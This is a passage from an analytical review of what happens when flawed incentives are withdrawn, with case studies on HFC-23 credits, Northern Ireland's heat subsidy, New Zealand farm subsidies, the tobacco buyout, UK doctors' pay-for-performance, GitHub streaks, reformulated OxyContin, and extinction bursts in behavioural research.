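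Because of the scheme's conversion rate, a credit could understate the emissions a factory prevented. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the study cites a later estimate of 14,800. By that estimate, each credit for gas that would otherwise have escaped represented a reduction of about 1.26 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Even if this argument is right, the scheme was not a good bargain. Buyers paid about €12 for reductions that cost a small fraction of that, and Wara and his colleague David Victor called the projects "a startlingly inefficient means for achieving emissions reductions". The average also hides gaming at individual factories. The result depends heavily on the study's assumption that factories installed incinerators only because of the credits, which is plausible given the cost.

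But the argument strengthens the case for having a replacement ready, because the more real destruction the credits were paying for, the more could be lost by withdrawing them.

### What replaced the credits

China introduced a much cheaper replacement. According to the *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024) from IGSD, an environmental law group, the government paid factories 4 yuan (about 65 US cents) for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent of HFC-23 they destroyed in 2014. The rate fell to 1 yuan by 2019, and the payments then stopped. From 2015, anyone building a new HCFC-22 plant also had to install equipment to dispose of HFC-23.

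Even the lower payments should have been enough to keep incinerators running. A factory destroying 140 tonnes of HFC-23 would have received about a million dollars for 2014 and more than $200,000 for 2019. Both far exceed the $35,000 running cost that Munnings and colleagues cite. The Environmental Investigation Agency adds that an agreement with the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries led China to build 13 new destruction facilities for 15 production lines that the carbon credits had never covered.

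China reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017. Together with India's order, these cuts should have brought worldwide emissions to 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Stanley and colleagues instead found about 14,900 tonnes that year and 15,900 in 2018, then the highest on record.

The rules have since become stricter. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires its parties to destroy HFC-23 from chemical production "to the extent practicable". China ratified it in 2021 and, from that September, banned factories from releasing the gas directly. A factory must stop production if its destruction and storage equipment fails. An amended regulation added automatic monitoring in 2024, and a detailed standard for calculating and reporting emissions took effect in March 2026.

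Emissions have fallen since their peak but remain far above the reported level. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), the latest United Nations assessment of the problem, puts observed emissions at about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 and about 14,000 in each year from 2022 to 2024. Known sources account for only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. The panel cannot explain the remaining roughly 10,000 tonnes, and it questions whether countries' reports are complete.

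Some of the missing gas comes from China. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates from measurements on a Korean island that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, whereas China reported about 900 for the whole country. The difference accounts for about 40 per cent of the worldwide gap. Nobody has recent estimates from atmospheric measurements for India, Russia or the United States, so their reports have had no comparable check.

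The gap between observed and reported emissions should not be counted as harm from ending the credits. The two had agreed well for 20 years before they diverged in 2015, when factories were already supposed to be operating under new arrangements. If factories reported destruction that never happened, those arrangements failed, and if the gas comes from an unknown source, it may have nothing to do with the credits.

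While factories were selling credits, outside inspectors had to verify the destruction. The end of the credits removed that reason for checking, and the gap opened soon afterwards. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Montzka and colleagues consider the cause unresolved. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel describes how weak checks could miss emissions even if nobody lied. A factory that measures its main vent four times a year might do so each time while the gas is going to the incinerator, and so report no emissions.

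### Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive

In November 2012 Northern Ireland began paying businesses and farms for heat from renewable sources, mostly boilers that burned wood pellets. The payments were to last 20 years. A similar scheme in Great Britain paid a high rate for roughly the first 1,300 hours of full-power use each year and a much lower rate after that. Northern Ireland left out the lower rate and, for most boilers, paid about 6 pence for every kilowatt-hour of heat, which was more than the pellets cost.

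An owner could therefore make money by producing heat that nobody needed. If the subsidy exceeded the cost of fuel by 1.5 pence per kilowatt-hour, for example, a 99-kilowatt boiler running for 6,000 hours a year would make a profit of almost £9,000 after fuel. Boilers of 100 kilowatts or more received a much lower rate, so some owners installed several smaller ones instead of a single large one. The scandal became known as "cash for ash".

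In 2015 officials decided to pay a lower rate for heavy use, but only for boilers that joined the scheme after the change. The heating industry learned of the plan well before the change took effect on 18 November. More than 900 applications arrived between September and November, nearly half of all the scheme ever received. A second, smaller rush came before the scheme closed to newcomers at the end of February 2016. The warning greatly increased the number of people with a stake in the old terms, as Kaplow's argument about delay would predict.

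Officials at one point projected that the Renewable Heat Incentive would cost Northern Ireland's own budget £490 million over 20 years. The public inquiry chaired by Sir Patrick Coghlin, which reported in March 2020, found that ministers, their advisers and officials had taken on a scheme they lacked the resources to run and had made a long series of mistakes. It concluded that corruption was not the cause of the scheme's failure.

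The government then reduced payments to people already in the scheme. From April 2017 it applied the lower rate for heavy use to all of them and capped the amount of heat each boiler could be paid for. In 2019, while Northern Ireland had no government of its own, the British Parliament cut the rates much further. Payments for a typical boiler fell from about £13,000 a year to about £2,000. Ministers said that European rules on state aid limited owners' average return to about 12 per cent.

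Individual owners' returns varied widely around the average. An owner who joined in 2013 had four years of generous payments before the 2017 change, while one who joined in the rush of November 2015 had less than a year and a half of them and might still have owed most of the money borrowed to buy the boiler. The late entrants' position resembles Tullock's transitional gains trap, although they did not have to buy a licence from an earlier owner. The cuts applied equally to late entrants who had gamed the scheme and to farmers who had only trusted a 20-year promise. The High Court rejected a challenge to the 2017 changes.

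If Northern Ireland had kept the original terms, it would have gone on paying people to waste heat with money taken from other public services. The cuts stopped most of that, but they left some owners who had bought boilers because of the scheme worse off than if it had never existed. Some owners said they would return to oil or gas, which would undo part of the scheme's purpose, but it is impossible to tell from the payments alone how many did.

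The political damage from Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive was larger than any boiler owner's financial losses. Martin McGuinness resigned as deputy First Minister in January 2017 over the handling of the scandal, and Northern Ireland went without a devolved government for three years. That harm came from the scheme's flaw and politicians' handling of it, not from the later tariff cuts. The agreement that restored the government in January 2020 promised to close the scheme and replace it with one that effectively cut carbon emissions.

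### New Zealand's farm subsidies

New Zealand's farmers lost much of their protected access to the British market after Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973. The government responded by paying them to produce more. It rewarded farmers for keeping more animals, helped them turn scrub into pasture and subsidised fertiliser. From 1978 it also guaranteed minimum prices for farm products. Common estimates put this support at 30 to 40 per cent of the gross income of sheep and beef farmers by the early 1980s.

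The number of sheep reached about 70 million in 1982, more than 20 for every person in the country. Some grazed on hill land that would not have been worth farming without the payments. The subsidies had also pushed up the price of land, and many farmers had borrowed heavily to buy it.

New Zealand's Labour government took office in July 1984 during a currency crisis and announced in its November budget that it would remove most support for farmers. Some payments stopped almost at once and others within a few years. People predicted that about 8,000 farms, or one in ten, would fail. Federated Farmers, the national farmers' organisation, later put the number of forced sales at about 800, or one in a hundred.

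Federated Farmers came to see the reform as a success and has promoted it abroad, so it has a reason to favor the lower figure. The count of forced sales also excludes families who sold before the bank insisted and those who stayed on their land with almost no income. But the original prediction would be right only if the count missed nine out of ten failures.

Several things kept the number down. Farmers postponed repairs, spent much less on fertiliser and took off-farm jobs. Lenders had little to gain from seizing land while its price was falling, and the state-owned Rural Bank wrote off part of some farmers' debts. The government also gave grants to people who decided to leave. The reform therefore ended the subsidies abruptly but dealt more gently with the debts that farmers had taken on because of them.

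Much of the damage fell on people who did not own farms. Fertiliser companies, contractors and shops in country towns lost business when farmers stopped spending. Farmers who had bought land shortly before the reform suffered more than neighbours who had owned theirs for decades, even if both had received the same subsidies. For neighbours without debts, the fall in land prices was mainly a loss on paper.

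The worst of these losses were transition harms. By 1990 the country had fewer than 60 million sheep. Farmers took the poorest land out of use and moved into dairying, deer and forestry. Government support has since remained among the lowest in the developed world, and farming is still one of the country's main export industries.

It is difficult to say how much of the hardship came from removing the subsidies. The government floated the currency in March 1985, and the currency's later rise reduced what exporters earned. Interest rates on some farm loans reached about 20 per cent. Both would have hurt farmers even if the subsidies had continued, so the 800 forced sales probably overstate the effect of withdrawing them. It is also unclear whether the government could have afforded to keep paying. A delay might only have led to a larger withdrawal a few years later, with more sheep and more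 debt.

### The American tobacco buyout

From the 1930s the United States limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, to keep the price up. Each quota, the right to sell a certain amount, was attached to a particular farm. Over time many quotas passed to people who didn't grow tobacco, such as heirs and retired farmers, who rented them to growers. The scheme was meant to support growers, but much of its benefit went to these owners, and rent became one of the growers' costs.

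By 2004 tobacco quotas were already losing their value. Americans were smoking less, manufacturers were buying cheaper leaf from abroad, and the government had cut the main quotas by about half since the late 1990s. Congress ended the quota system that October, starting with the 2005 crop. It paid quota owners $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and growers $3 a pound, spread over ten years. Someone who owned a quota of 10,000 pounds and also grew the tobacco would receive $10,000 a year. If the owner rented the quota to a grower, the owner would receive $7,000 a year and the grower $3,000.

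Owners received about $6.7 billion and growers about $2.9 billion. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout through a special charge, which they could pass on to smokers. Because the payments were made in instalments, they were worth less than their sum. At 5 per cent interest, ten yearly payments of $10,000, starting in a year, are worth about $77,000 at the outset.

The price of tobacco fell by about a fifth in 2005 and the harvest by about a quarter, though production partly recovered over the next two years. The number of farms growing tobacco fell by 72 per cent, from 56,977 in 2002 to 16,234 in 2007, according to the Department of Agriculture's census. The average area of tobacco per remaining farm roughly tripled.

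The drop of 40,000 tobacco farms includes many whose owners switched to raising something else or used the money to retire, so it is not a count of failed farms. The old system had kept production spread across small farms by making quotas hard to move from one place to another. Once Congress removed that restriction, larger growers could expand wherever costs were lowest. The payments compensated people for leaving but were not meant to preserve the small farms.

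The number of tobacco farms had already fallen by more than a third in the five years to 2002. If that rate had continued, there would have been about 36,000 in 2007, so the buyout seems to have accelerated the decline considerably. That estimate assumes a steady trend, but the quota cuts could have made the decline steeper. Farm workers and local businesses such as warehouses were the most likely to have lost, as they received nothing under the payment formula.

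The buyout also removed a limit on the production of a harmful crop, which in theory could have been a second-best problem, like breaking up the polluting monopoly. But the risk to health was small, because raw tobacco is only a small part of a cigarette's price and manufacturers could already import it.

### What four chosen cases can show

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often withdrawals do harm, because people remember them for a scandal, a surprising result or the large sums involved. When a government ends a flawed grant without ill effects, official inquiries and researchers rarely examine it. Successful reforms also have supporters who repeat the most flattering figures, as New Zealand's reform does.

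The histories help test broad claims. New Zealand's experience shows that an industry can survive the sudden removal of large subsidies. With the boiler subsidy, advance warning made the later withdrawal more painful. India's factories released gas that they already had the equipment to destroy, so a useful adaptation may not last without some reason to keep using it. The tobacco buyout compensated quota owners generously, but most of the small tobacco farms still disappeared.

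None of the four had a control group, and something else important was changing in each. Chemical production was growing, New Zealand's currency was rising, and Americans were giving up cigarettes. Northern Ireland comes closest to a fair comparison, because owners of similar boilers in Great Britain kept their payments. But the British scheme had always limited payments for heavy use, so those owners had adapted to a different incentive. Studies of changes to British doctors' pay have had better comparisons.

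## Natural experiments with a comparison group

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting more than 150 indicators of good care, such as checking the feet of patients with diabetes. Most general practices are small businesses owned by their doctors, and this scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, at first provided 20 to 25 per cent of their income. The health service dropped many of the indicators in 2014, and in 2016 Scotland abolished the scheme while England kept it. Researchers could therefore compare doctors who had lost a payment with similar doctors who still received it.

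The scheme was flawed because it paid practices for what they recorded. A practice could earn money for a patient's care plan by ticking a box, without showing that the plan was any good. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year and tended to be right at the target. But doctors accepted most of the indicators as good medicine, so ending the payments could reduce useful care as well as gaming.

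### Why a comparison group matters

The proportion of Scots with diabetes who had a flu vaccination fell from 78.2 per cent in the 2013–14 financial year to 69.0 per cent in 2018–19. Scotland stopped paying doctors for these vaccinations in between. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rate was already falling by 1.4 percentage points a year while the payments continued, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly blame the withdrawal for the whole 9.2-point drop.

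An interrupted time series allows for such trends. Researchers measure the rate several times before the payment ends, extend the trend forward and compare later rates with that projection. This shows whether the rate jumped when the payment ended, and whether it began to rise or fall at a different speed. The comparison can still be misleading if something else, such as a vaccine shortage, happened at the same time.

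A comparison group helps to rule out a shortage as the cause. England kept paying for the vaccinations, so a shortage across Britain would have lowered England's vaccination rate too. Morales and colleagues measured how far Scotland had departed from its trend and allowed for any similar departure in England. They estimate that after three years the withdrawal had lowered Scotland's rate by 2.4 percentage points. The margin of error ran from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.5, so the withdrawal may have had no effect.

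### Small gains and larger losses

Ho and colleagues found 30 studies of the scheme, 11 of which had enough data to compare recorded care with earlier trends. The table gives the median difference from those trends, in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | 1 year after payment began | 3 years after it began | 1 year after payment ended | 3 years after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
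| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic foot screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Three years after payment began, only 40 of 72 indicators were better than their earlier trends predicted. The data do not support the conclusion that the scheme left patients much worse off than if it had never existed, even though the later loss of 12.8 was much larger than the gain of 0.7.

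The two figures are hard to compare because they mostly describe different indicators. The gap is much smaller in the 14 groups of similar indicators for which Ho and colleagues had data on both changes. In those groups, recorded care was 1.4 points above trend three years after payment began and 3.9 points below trend three years after it ended.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes care would have kept improving as fast as it did before 2004, when new national guidelines were contributing to the improvement. For 11 indicators, the projection passed 100 per cent within three years, so Ho and colleagues had to leave them out of the three-year results. Recorded care had levelled off by the time payments ended, so the estimates of the effect of withdrawal are more reliable.

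Suppose 75 per cent of patients were getting a certain check when the scheme began, and the figure had been rising by 5 points a year. On that trend, it would reach 90 per cent after three years. If the actual figure is then 91, the scheme's measured benefit is 1 point. If the figure stays at 91 until the payment ends and then drops to 87, the measured loss is 4 points. Whether the scheme did more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it, even though the measured loss is larger than the measured benefit. If the figure would have stalled at 80 per cent, the scheme left it 7 points higher, but if it would have reached 95, the scheme left it 8 points lower.

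A separate English payment for screening patients for problem drinking provides stronger evidence of lasting damage. Morales and colleagues cite a study that found no benefit when the payment began in 2008, and a rapid fall in screening to below the 2008 level when it ended in 2015. The payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation to screen, an effect researchers have also looked for in laboratory experiments.

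### Payments that stopped, and one that came back

Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used the records of 2,819 English general practices with more than 20 million patients to compare 12 quality indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them. Within a year, recorded care had fallen on all 12 and changed little on the other six. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 percentage points.

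After three years, lifestyle advice was still 71.6 points below its expected level and thyroid testing was still 9.2 points below, according to Pulse's *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims*.

The six indicators are an imperfect comparison. Officials chose which payments to end, often picking those where performance was high and stable or where they thought the care was less important. Practices may also have moved some of their effort to the work that still paid.

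*Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) examines a scheme that paid doctors to check the physical health of people with serious mental illness every year. The scheme was introduced because these patients live about 20 years less than the general population, mostly because of preventable conditions. In 2013–14, 66 per cent of them had their body mass index checked. The payment for that check then ended, and the figure fell to 50 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent in the second. It stayed there until the payment returned in 2019, when it rose to 57 per cent.

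The scheme paid for blood pressure checks throughout, so Matias and colleagues used those as the comparison. They estimate that withdrawing the payment for body mass index checks reduced them by 14.3 points after two years, and that restoring it raised them by 10.2 points within a year. Almost half the patients still had their body mass index checked while there was no payment for it.

Some withdrawals did no visible damage. Morales and colleagues describe an earlier study of eight indicators that lost their payments, which found no decline up to 2012. For seven of them, another payment served as a replacement incentive by giving doctors an indirect reason to keep doing the work. For example, the scheme stopped paying them to measure heart patients' blood pressure but still paid them to control it, which they could not show without measuring it. In three other studies that found no decline,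 the payments had been part of a wider effort to improve care, which may have sustained the gains.

### Did care get worse, or only the records?

Scotland abolished the scheme to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients. It kept collecting data on some of the old indicators for three years, and Morales and colleagues compared 16 of them with the same indicators in England. Twelve were significantly worse after one year, and ten after three. The size of the decline depended heavily on how the information reached a patient's record.

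| Indicator | Change after three years, allowing for England (points) | How it reaches the record |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | −40.2 | Practice ticks a box |
| Foot screening in diabetes | −22.8 | Practice ticks a box |
| Controlled blood pressure in patients with hypertension | −13.7 | Practice enters a reading |
| Blood sugar below the loosest target in diabetes | −5.0 | Laboratory result arrives automatically |
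| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | −1.4 (not significant) | Mostly from electronic prescriptions |

Blood pressure control could seem to get worse when patients' blood pressure hadn't changed, because the scheme counted a patient with no recorded reading as having missed the target. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and has recorded 80 of them as meeting the target. If it starts typing 14 of those readings into its written notes instead of the field that the computer counts, its score falls to 66, even though a doctor who opens the notes can still see every reading.

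Morales and colleagues therefore gave most weight to prescriptions and laboratory results, and concluded that the withdrawal probably had small negative effects on care. Minchin and colleagues' finding that laboratory tests became less common in England after 2014 also suggests that care changed. But fewer tests may not mean worse care. Andrew Green of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, told Pulse that some patients, such as people with diabetes whose cholesterol was already under control, had never needed annual tests. His objection is less convincing for patients with serious mental illness, whose blood sugar tests fell by 37.5 points in three years.

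Prescriptions for contraception offer another way to distinguish changes in care from changes in record-keeping. From 2009 to 2014 the scheme paid practices to tell women about long-acting methods such as implants, injections and coils. Arrowsmith, Majeed and colleagues (2014) found in *Impact of Pay for Performance on Prescribing of Long-Acting Reversible Contraception* that prescriptions were stable before the payment began and rose by 4 per cent annually afterwards. When the payment ended, practices recorded giving the advice far less often. Bruce Guthrie, who worked on the 2018 study, said in an interview, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, that it would be very informative to know whether prescriptions had fallen too.

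Pasvol, Macgregor and colleagues (2021), in *Time trends in contraceptive prescribing in UK primary care 2000–2018*, found that the share of women aged 15 to 49 who received a long-acting contraceptive from their practice barely fell, from 6.7 per cent in 2013 to 6.5 per cent in 2018. Among those aged 15 to 19, it fell more, from 6.8 to 5.6 per cent. Teenagers are more likely to be choosing a method for the first time, so the advice may matter more to them. However, the study had no comparison group, and the government cut funding for sexual health clinics in the same year that the payment ended.

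None of these researchers measured whether patients had more strokes or heart attacks after the payments stopped. The scheme's effect on health is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which hospital admissions for the conditions covered by the scheme fell within three years by about 8 per cent relative to other admissions, and another in which deaths fell no faster than in similar countries.

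The indicators also leave out anything Scotland gained, such as time for problems the scheme had never paid for. Almost half the family doctors in a 2017 Pulse survey wanted to scrap the scheme completely. But BMJ Group's *Financial incentives alone are no magic bullet to improve quality, say researchers* reports that an editorial published with the 2025 review called an effective version of the scheme essential.

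### When the measurements stop too

If a payment is the main reason people keep records, ending the payment makes any harm harder to detect, as may have happened with HFC-23. Scotland avoided the worst of this problem by continuing to collect data, although its doctors had less reason to complete the records.

A change in east London shows that the old measure can become misleading. The 36 practices in the borough of Tower Hamlets could leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 left and that their scores on the national indicators fell slightly. But those practices were no longer paid for their national scores, so one would expect a small fall even if their patients were doing just as well.

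Morales and colleagues recommend collecting data for some time after a payment ends, and using data that depend as little as possible on what doctors choose to record. For example, records of blood pressure drugs could help show whether an apparent loss of blood pressure control was real. Guthrie suggests that health services choose at random which practices lose a payment first, which would make the comparison much more reliable.

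### Hearts that had "resolved"

One suspected form of gaming involved atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about four times as likely. From April 2006 the scheme paid practices to keep a register of patients with the condition and to prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots, to a target share of them. Marking a patient's condition as "resolved" removed the patient from the register. A practice with 65 of the 100 patients on its register taking anticoagulants would miss a 70 per cent target, but if it marked ten untreated patients as resolved, it would have 65 out of 90, or 72 per cent.

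Atrial fibrillation rarely goes away for good. *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives* (Quinn, Hosier and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which more than four-fifths of patients whose condition was recorded as "resolved" were not taking anticoagulants at the time, and their risk of stroke remained high. Before the payments, doctors in England and Scotland typically marked about 0.3 in every 1,000 patients as resolved each month. When the payments began, the rate rose by 1.55 per 1,000 in England and 0.79 in Scotland. The timing suggests gaming, but it does not show why any particular doctor changed a record.

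Scotland's typical rate was 1.14 while the payments lasted and 0.26 after they ended. Because the rate had already been falling gradually for years, this difference alone can't show that the withdrawal stopped the practice. Quinn and colleagues found no clear drop when the payments stopped. Their best estimate was a fall of 0.39, but the margin of error, from a fall of 3.21 to a rise of 2.42, is too wide to show whether the withdrawal made any difference. The gaming may have declined before the payments stopped because practices had already relabelled most of the patients they could.

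Ending the payment would not by itself correct the old records. A patient whom a practice had wrongly marked as resolved could stay off the register and go untreated for years. Any resulting strokes after 2016 would be residual harm, but Quinn and colleagues did not count them.

### GitHub's streak counters

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Until May 2016, each user's profile showed how many days in a row that person had contributed, as well as their longest streak. One trivial contribution a day was enough to maintain a streak. On 19 May, GitHub removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) examined what 433,138 users did before and after the removal.

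Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days that began in the first ten weeks of 2016, 4.4 per cent went on to pass 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent a year later. Among users on streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution fell from 36 to 32 per cent. Some of these users had apparently been doing the minimum to keep the count going.

The effect on weekend work is less clear. Moldon and colleagues estimate that its share fell by 2 to 10 points in the weeks around the change, depending on how many weeks they included. But over a full year it fell only from 21.88 to 21.79 per cent of all contributions, so most people's weekends can hardly have changed.

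Some users lost something they valued. Many who had joined public challenges to write code for 100 days in a row gave up as soon as the counters disappeared. Others reached 100 days and then stopped almost at once, so they evidently managed without a counter.

Every user lost the counters on the same day, so Moldon and colleagues had no comparison group. As a partial substitute, they repeated the weekend analysis as if the change had happened in other weeks of 2016. No earlier week showed such a large drop, but some weeks that autumn came close. They also had no measure of code quality, and GitHub kept a calendar of each user's activity, so part of the incentive remained. Even with these limitations, the study offers little evidence of harm.

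### OxyContin: a withdrawn product

Adaptation can be far more dangerous when it takes the form of addiction. The 2010 change to the painkiller OxyContin is a useful comparison because it shows what people did when something they depended on disappeared. However, the change withdrew a product rather than an incentive, since nobody had been rewarding people for misusing the drug.

OxyContin releases an opioid slowly over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the original pill could get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies. By 2014 misuse of OxyContin had fallen by about 40 per cent. Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

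Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states to test whether the new pill had caused the rise. If it had, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed almost the same course in states with high and low misuse, but in the year after the change they began to rise faster in the high-misuse states. Alpert and colleagues estimate 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse.

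Extending this result to the whole country, they attribute as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. They find no effect on total overdose deaths, because the rise in heroin deaths largely offset the fall in deaths from other opioids. The new pill may have kept some people from becoming addicted, but much of that benefit would take longer to appear.

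Other researchers doubt that the new pill mattered so much. Alpert and colleagues discuss a 2016 review by Compton and others, which argued that the pill could not be a main cause because heroin use was rising before 2010. They accept that heroin deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but say this does not explain why the increase became so much steeper in 2010. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as limited and mixed, and cites research that also dates the switch to heroin before 2010.

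Another possible cause is the police and regulatory crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with little medical supervision. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* argues that the crackdown left many addicted people unable to get or afford prescription opioids, and says the new OxyContin "may also have been a factor". To check for this, Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, which had a major crackdown in 2010 and 2011, and their results held. They also found that heroin deaths grew faster where OxyContin misuse had been more common, but not where painkiller misuse in general had been more common.

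These checks make it likely that the new pill led to more heroin deaths. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain, because it relies on differences between states to explain a national rise that probably had several causes.

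## Laboratory and field experiments on people and animals

Experimenters can remove a reward and leave everything else unchanged. When a government stops paying doctors or farmers, it usually removes a flawed incentive and part of their income together, often while other things are changing. Most of the rewards in these experiments were not flawed, and nobody gamed them. For example, rats ran to the end of a maze for food, and online workers earned a few cents for each sum they solved. The results therefore help to isolate the effect of losing a reward from complications such as having snakes to release or loans to repay.

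### A small reward after a large one

In 1928 the psychologist Elliott trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash, then switched them to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. According to *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, the rats slowed down, entered more blind alleys, and ran more slowly than rats that had received sunflower seeds from the start. Crespi found the same pattern in 1942 when he cut the amount of food at the end of a runway. Psychologists call this successive negative contrast.

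The rats that always received the smaller reward correspond to the town in the snakebite table that never introduced a bounty. By that comparison, cutting a generous reward was worse than giving the smaller one from the start.

The effect is often brief. *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* describes the standard modern test, in which rats drink a 32 per cent sugar solution for five minutes a day for ten days. The experimenter then switches them to a 4 per cent solution and compares them with rats that have only ever had the weaker one. *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* reports that, in a longer version of this test, the switched rats drank less than the comparison group in the first session after the change, but not measurably less in the next two.

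Stress may prolong the reaction to a reduced reward. *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* compared mice that handlers picked up by the tail with mice that they moved in a tunnel, a gentler method. Just after the switch to weaker sugar water, both groups took fewer licks at a time than mice accustomed to the weak solution. By the second test period, only the tail-handled mice still took fewer.

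Many researchers think the animals are frustrated because they expected more, though others dispute this. If frustration is the cause, the drop in performance is a transition harm, which ends when the animals' expectations adjust.

### Extinction bursts

Psychologists use the word "extinction" for ending the reward for a behaviour that used to earn one. The behaviour usually declines, but sometimes it first becomes more frequent. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022) call this temporary increase an extinction burst in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*.

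Bursts matter most in the treatment of people who injure themselves. Suppose a boy hits his head and adults rush over to comfort him. They want to protect him, but their attention may reward the hitting. If so, the attention is a flawed incentive, even if he isn't trying to manipulate anyone. A therapist might advise the adults to stop reacting. If a burst follows, he will hit himself more often for a while.

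Lerman and Iwata examined 113 sets of extinction data in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) and found bursts in 24 per cent of them. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour therapists, bursts occurred in 36 per cent of cases when therapists used extinction alone and in 12 per cent when they combined it with another procedure, such as rewarding a different behaviour. The therapists did not assign treatments at random, so some of the difference may come from the patients.

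Self-injury seems to carry a higher risk. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, which discusses objections to therapy based on applied behaviour analysis, describes a 1999 review by Lerman, Iwata and Wallace of 41 data sets from people whose treatment for self-injury included extinction. The review found bursts, increased aggression or both in nearly half the cases. These problems were considerably less common when extinction was part of a wider treatment. Some autism-rights activists also argue that withholding attention can traumatise a child, a harm that counting bursts would not measure.

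In 2024, Muething and colleagues again found bursts in 24 per cent of cases, according to Behaviorist Book Club. But Fisher and colleagues describe the estimates across clinical and laboratory studies as highly disparate. The estimates differ partly because of how researchers count bursts. In a pigeon experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, minute-by-minute records showed more bursts than whole-session totals did.

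Session totals can hide a burst of responding after a reward stops. Suppose a pigeon pecks a key ten times a minute, or 100 times in a ten-minute session. When the food stops, it pecks 25 times in the first minute, 10 times in the second and twice in each of the other eight. The total falls to 51, so a researcher who looks only at totals sees a steep decline and misses the burst. A brief burst hardly matters when a pigeon is pecking a key, but one minute of violent head-hitting can cause a serious injury.

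Shahan and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food, then stopped that food and offered either no alternative or one or six pellets elsewhere. Behaviorist Book Club's *The extinction burst* reports that the six-pellet alternative could prevent the burst. This makes it more likely that alternative rewards, and not just differences between patients, explain the lower rate of bursts in the clinical data.

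### When the substitute stops paying

A therapist who stops giving a boy attention for hitting his head will often teach him another way to get it, such as handing over a card. If the card later stops working, he may start hitting his head again, even though that still gets him no attention. Psychologists call this resurgence.

Researchers test for resurgence in three phases, which *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* describes. In the first phase, the destructive behaviour earns the reward. In the second, only the substitute behaviour does. In the third, neither does, and the researchers check whether the destructive behaviour returns.

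Resurgence is also a problem in ordinary treatment. Parents cannot keep responding to a card every few seconds, so therapists make the reward available less and less often. *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* compared a method that makes these cuts in small steps with one that tests the final schedule early and so tends to make larger cuts. Challenging behaviour returned in 9 of 13 treatments with the small steps and 15 of 25 with the larger ones. Within each method, the size of the cut did not clearly predict how much of the behaviour returned.

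With only 38 treatments, that comparison could easily miss a real advantage of going slowly. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* cites other studies in which large, sudden cuts in the alternative reward did bring the old behaviour back. It also cites evidence that a less generous alternative reward leads to less resurgence if it is later interrupted. A therapist therefore needs a reward rate high enough to maintain the substitute behaviour but low enough to limit resurgence if the reward stops.

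*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that resurgence looks more common than bursting partly because its definition is less demanding. If a boy hit himself at most 20 times an hour before treatment, only a rate above 20 counts as a burst. If treatment reduced the rate to 2, a later rise to 5 can count as resurgence. Even so, destructive behaviour in that study often rose to clinically unacceptable levels.

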